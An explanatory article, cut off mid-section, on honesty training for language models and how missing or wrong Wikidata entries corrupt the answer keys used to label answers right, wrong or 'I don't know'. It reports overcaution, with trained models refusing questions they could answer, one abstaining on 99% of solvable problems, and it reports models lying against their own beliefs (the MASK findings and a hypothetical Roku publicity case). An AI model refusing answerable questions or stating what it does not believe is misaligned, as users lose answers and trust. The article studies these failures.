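# Honesty training with faulty answer keys: how gaps and errors in databases such as Wikidata affect what a model says it knows

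## What is honesty training, and why does it need an answer key?

Honesty training is a set of methods for making a language model's answers, refusals and stated confidence match what the model knows. A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. When asked for a fact it never learned, a model often makes up a plausible answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, and all were wrong.

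After honesty training, a model should reply "I don't know" to a question like that, which researchers call abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists several grounds for abstaining, including ambiguous and harmful questions. Honesty training deals mainly with lack of knowledge. To teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know, a trainer has to find out which questions it can answer, usually by marking its answers against a list of reference answers, the answer key. Some large keys come from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, so an error in the database can become an error in the marking.

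### Honesty and accuracy

A model, like a person, can be honest and still be mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to have someone accept it as true, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else.

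Roku, an American maker of streaming devices, moved its headquarters from Los Gatos to San Jose, California, in 2019, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) notes in an audit of factual test questions. A model that learned mostly from older text might answer "Los Gatos" whenever someone asks in neutral terms. That answer would be false but honest. If an operator had the same model write publicity for the city of San Jose, it might name Roku as a local company while still answering "Los Gatos" in every neutral test. The publicity would then be correct about Roku, but the model would be lying by the definition above.

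Real models, too, can be more accurate without being more honest. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). A test that only marks answers right or wrong would have tended to rank the models trained with more computation as more honest.

Their honesty score compares a model's statement with its own belief, so it needs no answer key. Honesty training usually has a broader aim. Following Confucius, *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits when it doesn't know. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model's stated confidence should be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Trainers need an answer key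 to reward "I don't know", because they must first establish that the model doesn't know.

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer from what it has learned and those it cannot. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, use this boundary to sort a model's behaviour into four types. The model can answer correctly or refuse needlessly when it knows the answer, and admit ignorance or make something up when it doesn't. Training is supposed to reduce both needless refusals and made-up answers, but with most methods it is easier to reduce one at the expense of the other.

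### Three forms of training

The simplest form of honesty training gives the model examples to imitate. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) first runs the model over a set of questions and compares each answer with the reference. One question asks which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, and the reference answer is Bulgaria. If the model's answer matches, it trains on "Bulgaria" followed by "I am sure". If not, it trains on "Bulgaria" followed by "I am unsure". In a variant, an expression of ignorance replaces the answer. On three sets of unanswerable questions, such as how long a nonexistent animal lives, models trained on that variant refused at least 97% of the questions, up from between 2% and 28% before training.

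Models trained to imitate example replies tend to refuse too often. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from Meta, to reply that an unknown question "is beyond the scope of my knowledge". The model then either answered correctly or refused when it did not know the answer on up to 79% of test questions, but it also refused questions it could have answered. Training it on pairs of replies, a better and a worse one for each question, reduced the needless refusals.

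Reinforcement learning works on answers the model writes itself: the trainer scores them and adjusts the model towards those that score well. Everything then depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, Kalai and colleagues point out, guessing always pays. A random birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning a point, and "I don't know" has none. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, therefore give +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

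p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which beats the zero for abstaining only when p is above one half. They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with four sets of factual questions and no access to documents. A model trained with +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, abstentions included, got 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong, and so never abstained. With the three-way score it got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong, and abstained on the rest. That is a large drop in false answers for a modest loss of true ones.

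The size of the penalty can strongly affect how often a model abstains. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a very small model and grade-school arithmetic problems, in which a wrong answer lost λ points instead of one. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or roughly 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1–3% of problems. At four times the penalty, it abstained on 99% or more, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. It had learned to abstain without learning which problems it could solve. An experiment with one small model and one kind of problem can't show how common this is, but it does show that a higher rate of "I don't know" may have little to do with self-knowledge.

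The third form trains the confidence that a model states alongside its answer. This too can be done by imitation. Yang and colleagues train a model to open with "I'm about 90% confident" if nine in ten of its sampled answers were right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81. A wrong answer at 20% confidence gets only −0.04.

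The effect of this rule takes a few lines to work out. If the answer matches the key with probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward has slope 2(p − q) in q, so it peaks when the stated confidence q equals p. Its peak value is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to match the key. In tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for a model trained with this reward, compared with 0.37 for one trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same, at 62% and 63%. Here p is the chance of matching the key, which equals the chance of being right only if the key is right.

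### Why the trainer needs a key

Each of these methods needs someone or something to mark answers as right or wrong. Depending on the method, the mark determines whether an answer gets "I am sure" or "I am unsure", +1 or −1, or a reward or a penalty for high confidence. Newer work also depends on such marks. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reruns R-Tuning and TruthRL for comparison and uses a correctness judge for both. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), which looks for a better signal of a model's confidence than its words, still scores every answer against a reference.

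Yang and colleagues treat a model as knowing a fact if it answers a question about it correctly. Looking inside the model to see what it knows would be better, but they give two reasons why trainers don't. Developers rarely disclose what text a model was trained on, and a model that has learned a fact may still fail to produce it when asked. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes several other training sets whose builders also define the boundary of a model's knowledge by whether it can answer correctly.

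The boundary between known and unknown questions depends on the method. Cheng and colleagues normally count a question as known only if all ten sampled answers are right, whereas Wei and colleagues, when they label questions for supervised training, count one as unknown only if all 256 samples are wrong. The same question can easily be known under one method and unknown under the other. *REIN* (2026), which also samples answers to find the boundary, describes the result as an empirical estimate that depends on the number of samples and the settings, not proof that the model lacks the knowledge.

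A trainer can partly do without a key by checking whether the model keeps giving the same answer. Zhang and colleagues sorted questions by how much ten sampled answers varied, which generally worked better than sorting by correctness, although their training examples still contained the reference answers. Ni and colleagues first train a model to predict its own consistency and then correct it with marked answers. They added the correction because consistency alone left the models overconfident. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, as in the Los Gatos example. With 1,000 marked questions, they got about 98% of the performance that more than 560,000 gave.

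Trainers infer that a model doesn't know an answer when its response doesn't match the key. Cheng and colleagues treat a factual error as a sign that the model may lack the knowledge. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than to have learned something false. That seems reasonable for quiz questions but less so for a company's old address, which could appear many times in the model's training data.

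Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, tested the inference with Pythia, a model whose training text is public. They searched that text for documents containing the answers to their questions, and found answers to 94.7% of the questions that the ten-out-of-ten rule classed as unknown. The model may not have retained every fact in its training text, and the search relied on another language model to judge relevance, with which human annotators agreed 83% of the time. But these doubts are too small to explain so high a figure, so the ten-out-of-ten rule seems to measure unsteady recall more than ignorance.

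The inference also requires the answer key to be correct, and searching for documents that support the reference answer does not test whether that answer is correct.

### Wikidata as a source of keys

Wikidata is a free database of facts that the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, has hosted since 2012. Each thing it describes, such as a person, a city or a company, is an item with its own number. Each kind of fact, such as "headquarters location" or "official language", is a property. A statement joins an item and a property to a value, as in "Roku, headquarters location, San Jose". Editors can add references to show where a fact came from and dates to show when it was true. They can also change a statement's rank from the default, "normal", to "preferred" for the best or most current value, or to "deprecated" for a value they consider wrong but want to keep on record. An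 old address can therefore correctly remain beside a new one, provided that someone has added the new one and set the ranks or dates.

Wikidata gives each item its own number, which distinguishes things that share a name. For example, *Audi R8* is the name of both a racing car and a sports car, and each has its own item. A question that uses only the name doesn't specify which car it means. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) reports this case from cleaning a set of questions drawn from the database. It also reports that the SNES-CD, a games console, had both Sony and Nintendo listed as its maker.

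Anyone can edit Wikidata, with or without an account, and automated programs do much of the editing. It had some 1.65 billion statements by early 2025 and about 122 million items in 2026. It recently had around 39,000 active accounts and 68 administrators. That is roughly 3,000 items per active account, so most items can get little regular attention.

Wikidata appeals to trainers because its data are free to reuse and, as Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase* stresses, readable by both machines and people. A trainer can use one sentence pattern, such as "Where is the headquarters of …?", to turn thousands of statements into questions with answers attached. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) describes a dataset of up to 100,000 item-property pairs for each of 41 properties, with all the valid values on record. Paying people to write that many questions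 would cost much more.

Honesty training already uses keys of this kind, sometimes through one or two intermediate datasets. The question about Georgi Parvanov comes from ParaRel, a collection that *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) introduced. ParaRel takes its facts from T-REx, a subset of Wikidata matched to Wikipedia text. It supplies nearly a quarter (134,199 of 567,647) of the training questions that Ni and colleagues assembled. Some keys come from other sources, such as TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions that Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use for training.

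*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found in its audit that Wikidata still listed Roku's headquarters as Los Gatos, years after the company had moved to San Jose. A trainer who built an answer key from that entry would mark "San Jose" wrong. If a model gave that answer, R-Tuning would train it to say "Los Gatos" followed by "I am unsure". TruthRL would take a point away for "San Jose" and give full marks for "Los Gatos". Missing entries can also cause errors, because a trainer who counts every unrecorded fact as false would mark a true answer wrong if the database had no entry for it.

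## How does a database entry become a label of "right", "wrong" or "I don't know"?

To turn a Wikidata statement into a training label, a trainer chooses the statement, writes a question about it, collects the accepted spellings of the answer, gets replies from the model, compares them with the answer key and assigns a label. Mistakes can happen at every step, so even a correct entry can produce a wrong label.

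### From a statement to a question

Trainers either query the live database or work from a snapshot, a copy from one date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a test of how many facts models know, drew 557 of its 1,400 questions from Wikidata queries. Bojie Li, who built the test, sampled items by how often people view their Wikipedia pages, so that the questions ranged from famous subjects to obscure ones.

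A trainer can introduce an error while copying a correct entry into the answer key. If the trainer copies a company's old address but leaves out the end date or lower rank that marks it as old, the key will give that address as the company's current one.

The wording of a question usually comes from a template, one for each property. *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (2024) lists typical ones, such as "Who was the screenwriter for [subj]?", where a film's name replaces "[subj]". Each template has to fit thousands of items, and its wording doesn't always make clear which property it asks about. The same list includes two location properties, Wikidata's P131 and P276. P131 gives the administrative area a thing is in, while P276 can give a more specific place. For a museum in a city park, P131 could hold the city and P276 the park. Both are good answers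 to "Where is the museum?", but a trainer who built the answer key from one property would mark the other answer wrong.

Dates cause similar trouble. Wikidata has separate properties for the date an institution was founded and the date it opened. Suppose a museum was founded in 1898 and opened in 1905. A template that pairs the question "When did the museum open?" with the founding date would lead to 1898 being marked right and 1905 wrong. The entry would be correct, but the marking would contain both a false acceptance (a false answer marked right) and a false rejection (a true answer marked wrong).

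A template that inserts only a name can also leave a question ambiguous, as with the Audi R8. Li found this fault in about 12% of the Wikidata questions in the three most obscure of the test's seven levels. "Putnam" could be a place in any of several American states, and many paintings are called "Madonna and Child". A model that answered correctly about another Putnam would be marked wrong. Li therefore added a second detail to each question, such as the state or the year, from a field other than the one that held the answer. This works only if the second field is also correct. A later automatic check found that 29 questions, about 5% of those from Wikidata, still lacked such a detail even though the item shared its name with another of the same type. Li chose many of these items for their obscurity, so the rate is probably lower in question sets about famous things.

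Some questions generated from databases make no sense. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) examined question sets built from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. One question implied that the politician Ricardo Jiménez Oreamuno was an architect. Another was which company makes a product used for flow measurement, because Wikidata listed "flow measurement", a task, as the product of a company called Sage Metering. A model would have good reason to decline the question about Jiménez, however much it knew about him.

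### Which answers count

Even a clear question needs a list of acceptable answers. A model that knows where the Empire State Building is might say "NYC", "New York" or "New York City". Wikidata stores alternative names for many items, and a trainer can add them to the answer key, but a correct answer can still be marked wrong if it uses a name that editors haven't entered. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* reports an extreme case in which the reference answer was "Q9397141", the number of an item that had no name in ordinary language, so even a model that knew the answer would be very unlikely to match it.

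Other questions have several true answers, and the key may list only some of them. The same paper criticizes a question about a mathematician with a principle named after them, since many mathematicians have one. A trainer can avoid part of this problem by using only properties that normally have a single value. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of what models know but don't say, did this by keeping only four properties: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. Even these can have more than one value, because people remarry and musicians change labels.

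### Comparing the model's answer with the key

The trainer needs a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key. Zhang and colleagues check whether the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the model's output contain the key's answer. They rejected exact matching because they couldn't fully control how the model phrased its replies. Their rule accepts "Bulgaria, in southeastern Europe" where the key has "Bulgaria". It would reject "NYC" if the key had only "New York City", and it would also reject a right answer that came after a long preamble. It could accept a reply that began "Not Bulgaria".

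Many trainers now use a second language model as a judge to compare the model's answer with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues give an example in which the reference answer was that the singer Lizzo had never won the Grammy for Album of the Year. The model answered "0", and the judge correctly accepted it. A simple comparison of words would have marked it wrong.

Wei and colleagues also tried training with a rule-based check in place of the language-model judge. On CRAG, a set of questions that comes with web pages to search, the resulting model gave false answers to only 3.6% of questions. But its truthfulness score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was −3.6, so it got almost nothing right and abstained on about 96% of the questions. The model trained with the judge got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong. They attribute the difference to the judge's better handling of partly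 correct answers and subtle errors. If the rule rejected most true answers because of their wording, abstaining would have been the safest reply, which fits the result.

But a better judge can't correct the answer key. Wei and colleagues instruct their judge to treat the reference answer as always correct and, when the reference is a set of items, to require exactly the same items in the model's answer. The judge would therefore have to mark a fuller answer wrong even if it could detect that the reference was missing an item. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a manual audit put the judge's error rate at 0.1–0.2%, while 12% of the obscure Wikidata questions had ambiguous names. The questions and their answers were therefore a much larger source of error in that test than the judge.

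### The sorting rules

In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues compare a single model answer to each question with the answer key. If the two match, the question goes into the "certain" set, and otherwise it goes into the "uncertain" set. The training data then adds "I am sure" after the key's answer for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones. One variant instead replaces the key's answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 expressions of ignorance, such as "It is not known".

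The uncertain set can be large. Before training, the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested matched the key on 36% to 42% of the ParaRel test questions from the same pool as the training questions. Most of the training questions therefore probably went into the uncertain set, which would have combined questions the models couldn't answer with any that had wrong answers in the key.

Wei and colleagues use a more lenient rule for one of the baselines in their TruthRL paper. They sample 256 answers to each question, with settings that let the answers vary. If the judge finds none of them correct, they call the question "out of knowledge", replace its reference answer with "I don't know" and train the model to imitate that. If the judge finds at least one correct, they keep the reference answer. They also call this baseline R-Tuning, although the original method uses only one answer per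 question.

Suppose a museum has three founders, Anna Berg, Tomas Lind and Clara Holm. Wikidata lists only Berg, so the key for "Who founded the museum?" has one name. The model answers "Clara Holm" in all 256 samples. The answer is true, but the judge marks it wrong every time, so the question gets the label "I don't know". R-Tuning would classify the question the same way after one answer and train the model on "Anna Berg" followed by "I am unsure".

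More samples wouldn't help. Let s be the chance that one sampled answer matches the key. If the samples are independent, the chance that none of n samples matches is

(1 − s)ⁿ.

If the model named Berg once in a hundred answers, s would be 0.01. Ten samples would all miss about 90% of the time, but 256 would all miss only about 8% of the time, so the larger sample would usually contain a match. If the model never names Berg, s is zero and the chance of no match is 1 for any n. Extra samples reduce the effect of chance on the model's replies, but they don't correct for the missing founders, because the trainer compares every sample with the same incomplete list.

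Wei and colleagues applied their rule to CRAG, so the museum example is a hypothetical case of using the rule with an incomplete Wikidata key. The example also assumes that the model names the same founder every time. If the model sometimes named Berg, the question might keep its original answer, and the model would then learn a true but incomplete answer.

A complete answer does not solve the problem either. If the model listed all three founders, R-Tuning's check would accept the list as long as Berg's name came early enough. TruthRL's judge would probably reject it for not matching the reference.

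Methods that train a model to state its confidence, such as that of Yang and colleagues, can go wrong on the same question. If the model named Berg in two samples out of ten and one of the other founders in eight, all ten answers would be true, but only two would match the key. The model would therefore learn to say it was about 20% confident.

Filtering for consistent answers doesn't remove the error either. *Purging the Gray Zone* describes a stricter version of R-Tuning that samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. This removes many lucky guesses, which the paper counts as label noise (labels that differ from the truth). But the museum question scores ten wrong out of ten, so the filter keeps it.

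The version of R-Tuning that sorts questions by consistency could make a worse error by correctly identifying that a model is certain of its answer and then training it to say it is sure of a false one. Zhang and colleagues put the half of the questions with the most varied answers into the uncertain set and the rest into the certain set, then attach the key's answer to the questions in both. A model that always answered "Clara Holm" would count as certain and train on "Anna Berg", "I am sure", which is at least true. But a model that always gave Roku's current headquarters, San Jose, would train on "Los Gatos", "I am sure", which is false.

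The lack of a match doesn't prove ignorance even when the key is perfect, as the search of Pythia's training text suggested. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from three models and found no correct answer for 56% of the questions. They also trained a simple classifier to judge candidate answers from the model's internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. A rule based on sampling would also label these questions "I don't know". The label may therefore reflect ignorance, knowledge the model doesn't express or a fault in the key.

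Wei and colleagues tried building the label into the reward. When none of the model's sampled answers to a question had been marked correct, "I don't know" earned +1 and any other reply −1. For the museum, the model would gain a point for saying "I don't know" when it knew the answer. This variant scored 32.7 on CRAG, against 37.2 for plain TruthRL. They suggest this was because the labels stayed fixed while what the model knew changed during training.

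### Which question sets come from Wikidata

Four widely used question sets take their facts from Wikidata. ParaRel gets them through T-REx. EntityQuestions turns Wikidata statements directly into questions, as Gekhman and colleagues note, and PopQA does the same with its own templates. 2WikiMultihopQA combines Wikidata statements with Wikipedia articles to make questions that take more than one step, such as where a film's director was born. An error in any statement used in such a question can make the answer wrong.

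Only two of the four are used for training in the honesty work described here. Ni and colleagues' collection, HonestyBench, contains one standard answer for each training question and twenty sampled answers from each of three models, marked for correctness.

| Question set | Questions for honesty training | Questions for testing |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 134,199 (Ni and colleagues); 5,575 (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,000 (Ni); 19,558 (Zhang) |
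| 2WikiMultihopQA | 167,454 (Ni) | 12,576 (Ni) |
| PopQA | none | 14,267 (Ni) |
| EntityQuestions | none | about 1,700 (Gekhman and colleagues) |

Gekhman and colleagues also used about 2,000 EntityQuestions items to train their classifier, but they didn't train the language models on them.

ParaRel and 2WikiMultihopQA together supply 301,653 of HonestyBench's training questions, or 53%. Errors in Wikidata could make the answers to these questions wrong. The rest come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose answers don't come from Wikidata statements. Nobody has measured the error rate of the entries behind most of the Wikidata-based questions, so we don't know how many of their answers are wrong.

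A single bad statement may affect several questions, because ParaRel contains many wordings of each fact. When Zhang and colleagues removed the duplicates, the number of questions fell from 253,448 to 25,133. HonestyBench uses 137,199 ParaRel questions for training and testing combined, so it probably has about five wordings of each fact on average. Ni and colleagues picked their 3,000 test questions at random from the whole set. If they did not first group the wordings by fact, many test questions will have another wording of the same fact in the training set, with the same reference answer. A model that learned an error from one wording could then be marked correct for repeating it in another.

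Ni and colleagues use PopQA only for testing, so its errors can't mislabel a training example in HonestyBench, but they can still distort the test results. PopQA makes up 43% of the questions that test how well training carries over to unfamiliar material. If its key is wrong about a fact that a model knows, the model's justified confidence will count as overconfidence.

### Labels from text passages

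Trainers can also build abstention data without using a database as the answer key. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is the technical report on six open language models from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the abstention data, the team collected passages from public sources, including some structured records that it turned into readable text. A language model wrote six questions about each passage, each with a short answer and a supporting quotation. Automatic filters removed or rewrote questions that made no sense without the passage, and a further check confirmed that the passage supported the answer.

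A language model then reviewed each question and either kept the answer or replaced it with "I don't know". It replaced answers that depended on a particular product, version, legal jurisdiction or moment in time, such as the calories in a product or current statistics without a date. It kept answers about general facts and clearly dated historical facts.

This label depends on the question, whereas R-Tuning and the TruthRL baseline assign theirs when the model fails to match a key. That removes some of the errors described above. The review would probably label an undated question about Roku's headquarters "I don't know", so an old passage couldn't cause "San Jose" to be marked wrong. But the label is weak evidence of what the trained model knows, because a model could know a product's calorie count and still learn to decline the question.

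At the last step, the team generated four replies to each question and kept only those that abstained or were fully correct according to the reference answers. If a passage about the museum mentioned only Anna Berg, three replies might correctly name Clara Holm and one might abstain, and only the abstention would be kept. Discarding a true answer is less harmful than training the model against it, but the remaining examples would still teach the model to abstain. The team kept the web address and date of every passage, along with the original answer behind each "I don't know", so someone who suspected such an error could trace it to its source.

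## What happens when a fact missing from the database is treated as false?

If Wikidata doesn't list a statement, the statement may be false, or nobody may have entered it yet. A trainer who marks answers against the database has to assume one or the other, and the wrong assumption can lead them to mark many true answers as errors.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ways to interpret a missing fact. The closed-world default treats it as false, while the open-world reading treats it as undecided. Partial completeness is a compromise that treats a missing value as false if the item has at least one recorded value for the same property, and as undecided if it has none.

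Suppose Maria Keller has four children, Jonas, Lea, Felix and Nina, and Wikidata lists only Jonas and Lea. Otto is no relation of hers.

| Rule | Is Felix her child? | Is Otto her child? | Is Felix her child, if Wikidata lists no children at all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world default | No (wrong) | No (right) | No (wrong) |
| Open-world reading | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Partial completeness | No (wrong) | No (right) | Undecided |

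Under the open-world reading, a trainer makes no mistakes about Maria's family but can't rule out Otto or anyone else. A trainer who used only this reading could reward right answers but would never have grounds to penalize a wrong one. To mark "Paris" wrong when Wikidata gives someone's birthplace as Warsaw, the trainer also has to assume that a person has only one birthplace.

Razniewski and colleagues measure how full a record is by its recall, the number of recorded values divided by the number of true ones. For Maria's children, recall is 2/4, or 50%. They call a record complete only when recall is 100%. Both measures depend on knowing what a full list would contain, which is unclear for some properties, such as hobbies. Einstein played the violin, but it is hard to say whether his walks were also a hobby.

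### "No value" and "unknown value"

Wikimedia's technical documentation describes two markers that Wikidata's editors can enter instead of leaving a gap. "No value" means that there is no value, while "unknown value" means that there is one but it is unknown. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) gives the example of Angela Merkel, who has no children. If an editor enters "no value" for her children, a trainer can safely mark any name the model gives as wrong.

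Editors seldom use "no value". A later revision of the same paper counted 135,000 such statements in August 2021. That is about one for every 9,000 of the 1.2 billion statements Wikidata held in 2023. Two properties accounted for 53% of the "no value" statements. One was "country", almost always for geographical features in Antarctica, and the other was "follows", where "no value" shows that a work isn't a sequel.

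There seems to be no count of the "unknown value" statements in Wikidata. Wikimedia's developers wanted one, but the public query service timed out even on a single property, place of death, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate common qualifiers for "unknown value" statement main snaks*.

Wikidata's markers "unknown value" and "no value" are easy to confuse. A reviewer of *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* suspected that the study had described "unknown value" but counted "no value" instead. A trainer who made the same mistake could teach a model that a woman had no father when his identity is simply unknown.

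Neither marker shows that a list of several children is complete. In *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*, Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (2016) mention an extension to Wikidata that lets contributors mark a list as complete by hand. Without that information, a trainer can't tell a complete list of two children from Maria's incomplete one.

### How much is missing?

Galárraga and colleagues measured the gaps in a copy of Wikidata from December 2015. For properties that everyone has exactly once, such as a birthplace, they counted a record as complete if it had a value. For most of the others, they sampled 200 items per property and showed paid workers the recorded values. The workers looked for missing values on the first four web pages in a search. The researchers kept only the cases in which three workers agreed, 55% of the total.

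The table gives the share of records that were complete. The record of a person with no children counts as complete if Wikidata lists none. "Well-documented items" are the 5% with the most facts in the database. The researchers used the number of facts as a measure of fame.

| Property | All items | Items with at least one value | Well-documented items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 3% | 100% | 16% |
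| Citizenship | 27% | 95% | 38% |
| Birthplace | 36% | 100% | 90% |
| Spouse | 40% | 88% | 29% |
| Children | 54% | 15% | 25% |
| Film director | 68% | 100% | 95% |
| Place of death | 81% | 100% | 97% |
| Place of graduation | 82% | 80% | 57% |

The figures for all items show how often the closed-world default would have been right; for example, it would have been wrong about the fathers of 97% of people. The figures for items with at least one value show how often assuming partial completeness would have been right, and they matter more for most answer keys. A question template needs a recorded value as its answer, so it never produces a question about the children of someone with none listed. Once Wikidata lists one child, the trainer marks every other name wrong. Many trainers therefore rely, knowingly or not, on partial completeness.

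Treating a missing fact as false is safe for birthplaces. The 100% completeness figure follows from how the researchers defined completeness, but the definition is reasonable because nobody has a second birthplace. The assumption looks very unsafe for children, since only 15% of the lists with at least one child were complete. That figure is uncertain, however, because the published rates imply that a random sample of 200 people would have included only about seven with any child on record. In YAGO, another large database that the researchers tested in the same way, the figure was higher but still only 36%.

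Records of birthplaces, deaths and film directors were much more complete for famous subjects, but records of children, spouses and places of graduation seem to have been less complete for them. One likely reason is that the web has more information about famous people, so the workers could find a child missing from the database. For an obscure person, they would often have found nothing and called the record complete. If so, the completeness figures for all items are too high for these properties. These results also rest on very few famous people, so the reversal is only a hint. A real reversal would be a problem for honesty training, because a language model is most likely to have learned about the families of famous people.

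The study didn't compare people by gender, region or language. Editors work from published sources, so a group with fewer sources would probably have emptier records, but these figures don't measure the difference. The figures are also from 2015, and Wikidata is much larger now, so the current rates could be very different. Even so, some properties were so empty then that they probably still have large gaps.

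Gaps can also be temporary. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* found that almost half a million statements about people disappeared from Wikidata between January 2017 and January 2018. About 15% of them were back a year later, so their removal had presumably been a mistake. An answer key built from a snapshot taken in between would have lacked them.

### What a model may know that Wikidata lacks

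A missing fact harms honesty training most when the model knows it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Blerta Veseli and colleagues tested whether BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, could fill gaps in Wikidata. For each of 41 properties, they gave it sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of France is …". They used facts already in Wikidata to find the confidence level above which 90% of the model's answers were right. They then had it predict missing facts, kept the answers above that level and had people check a selection.

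The best results were for people's native languages. Wikidata held about 260,000 such statements, and the team estimated that BERT could raise the total to 5.8 million, with about 82% of the additions right. The closed-world default would therefore count roughly 4.5 million true statements as false, along with about a million that really were false. BERT could also have raised the number of recorded citizenships from 4.2 million to 5.3 million, with 90% of the additions right.

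BERT did poorly on most other properties. On an older test that used well-known subjects, it could name the makers of 86% of products while staying 90% accurate, but this fell to 3% on a random sample from Wikidata, which included many items with no Wikipedia page or English name. For native languages, the drop was only from 68% to 61%. BERT could also do well on properties for which its training text had stated few of the facts directly, so it must have been inferring many of its answers, perhaps from people's names. Inferring a fact is weaker than remembering it, but it is reasonable for a model to answer when it is right 82% of the time.

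BERT is now mainly of historical interest. Current models are much larger and were trained on far more text, so they probably contain many more of the facts that Wikidata lacks.

### How a gap becomes a label

The most direct effect is that a test can mark a correct answer wrong because the database doesn't list it. *KGValidator* (Boylan, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) shows this happening in tests of programs that predict missing database entries. A program may correctly name a book by James Joyce and lose credit because the test's list doesn't include that book.

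The effect on an answer key depends on the question. Suppose a trainer asks a model to name one of Maria Keller's children, and the model is equally likely to give any of the four names. The trainer will mark half of its true answers wrong. In general, if the key contains a share r of the true values and the model chooses evenly among all of them, the rate of false rejection is

α = 1 − r.

The rate will be lower if the model tends to name the recorded children, which is plausible because editors and models learn from many of the same sources. It will rise to 1 if the trainer asks for all of Maria's children and, like TruthRL's judge, accepts only the exact list in the key. Asking how many children she has is no better, because the trainer would mark "four" wrong and "two" right.

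A trainer can also treat a question as unanswerable because the database has no value for it. Honesty training needs questions that the model should decline, and items with missing values are an easy source. A trainer could ask who the fathers were of people with no recorded father, and mark "I don't know" as the correct answer. In 2015, this would have covered almost everyone in Wikidata. Where the model could have named the father, it would be trained to say "I don't know" instead.

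Wikidata's "no value" and "unknown value" markers would support better labels. "No value" justifies the answer "none", and "unknown value" makes "I don't know" a sensible reply, though someone outside Wikidata may know the answer. If an entry is simply missing, neither answer is justified.

A trainer might use a language model to sort these cases. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this in *When Absence Is Evidence*. In one example, the model must say whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, given a list of titles without that phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it contains only the top 20 search results, or only the papers in the main track, the answer is unknown. They built 2,500 pairs of this kind, keeping the question and the listed facts the same and changing only the coverage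 of the list.

Models from three families often answered "no" when the list was incomplete, especially when the wording only implied that it was incomplete. Changing the instructions mostly replaced these mistakes with the opposite mistake of answering "unknown" when the list was complete. The problem also appeared with real conference proceedings and drug labels. A trainer who asks a model to judge whether a Wikidata entry rules something out should therefore expect it to wrongly treat some missing facts as false.

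### Unsupported claims in longer answers

A trainer can check a longer answer by splitting it into claims and looking each one up, but needs a third label for claims that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts, and has to decide how to treat them. Two methods from 2025 treat these claims differently. Both use Wikipedia as the reference, so they show how the choice works in practice but don't measure the effect of gaps in Wikidata.

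In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Another language model splits the reasoning into claims and compares each with passages from a November 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. Each claim scores 1 if the passages support it and 0 otherwise, and the average score becomes part of the reward.

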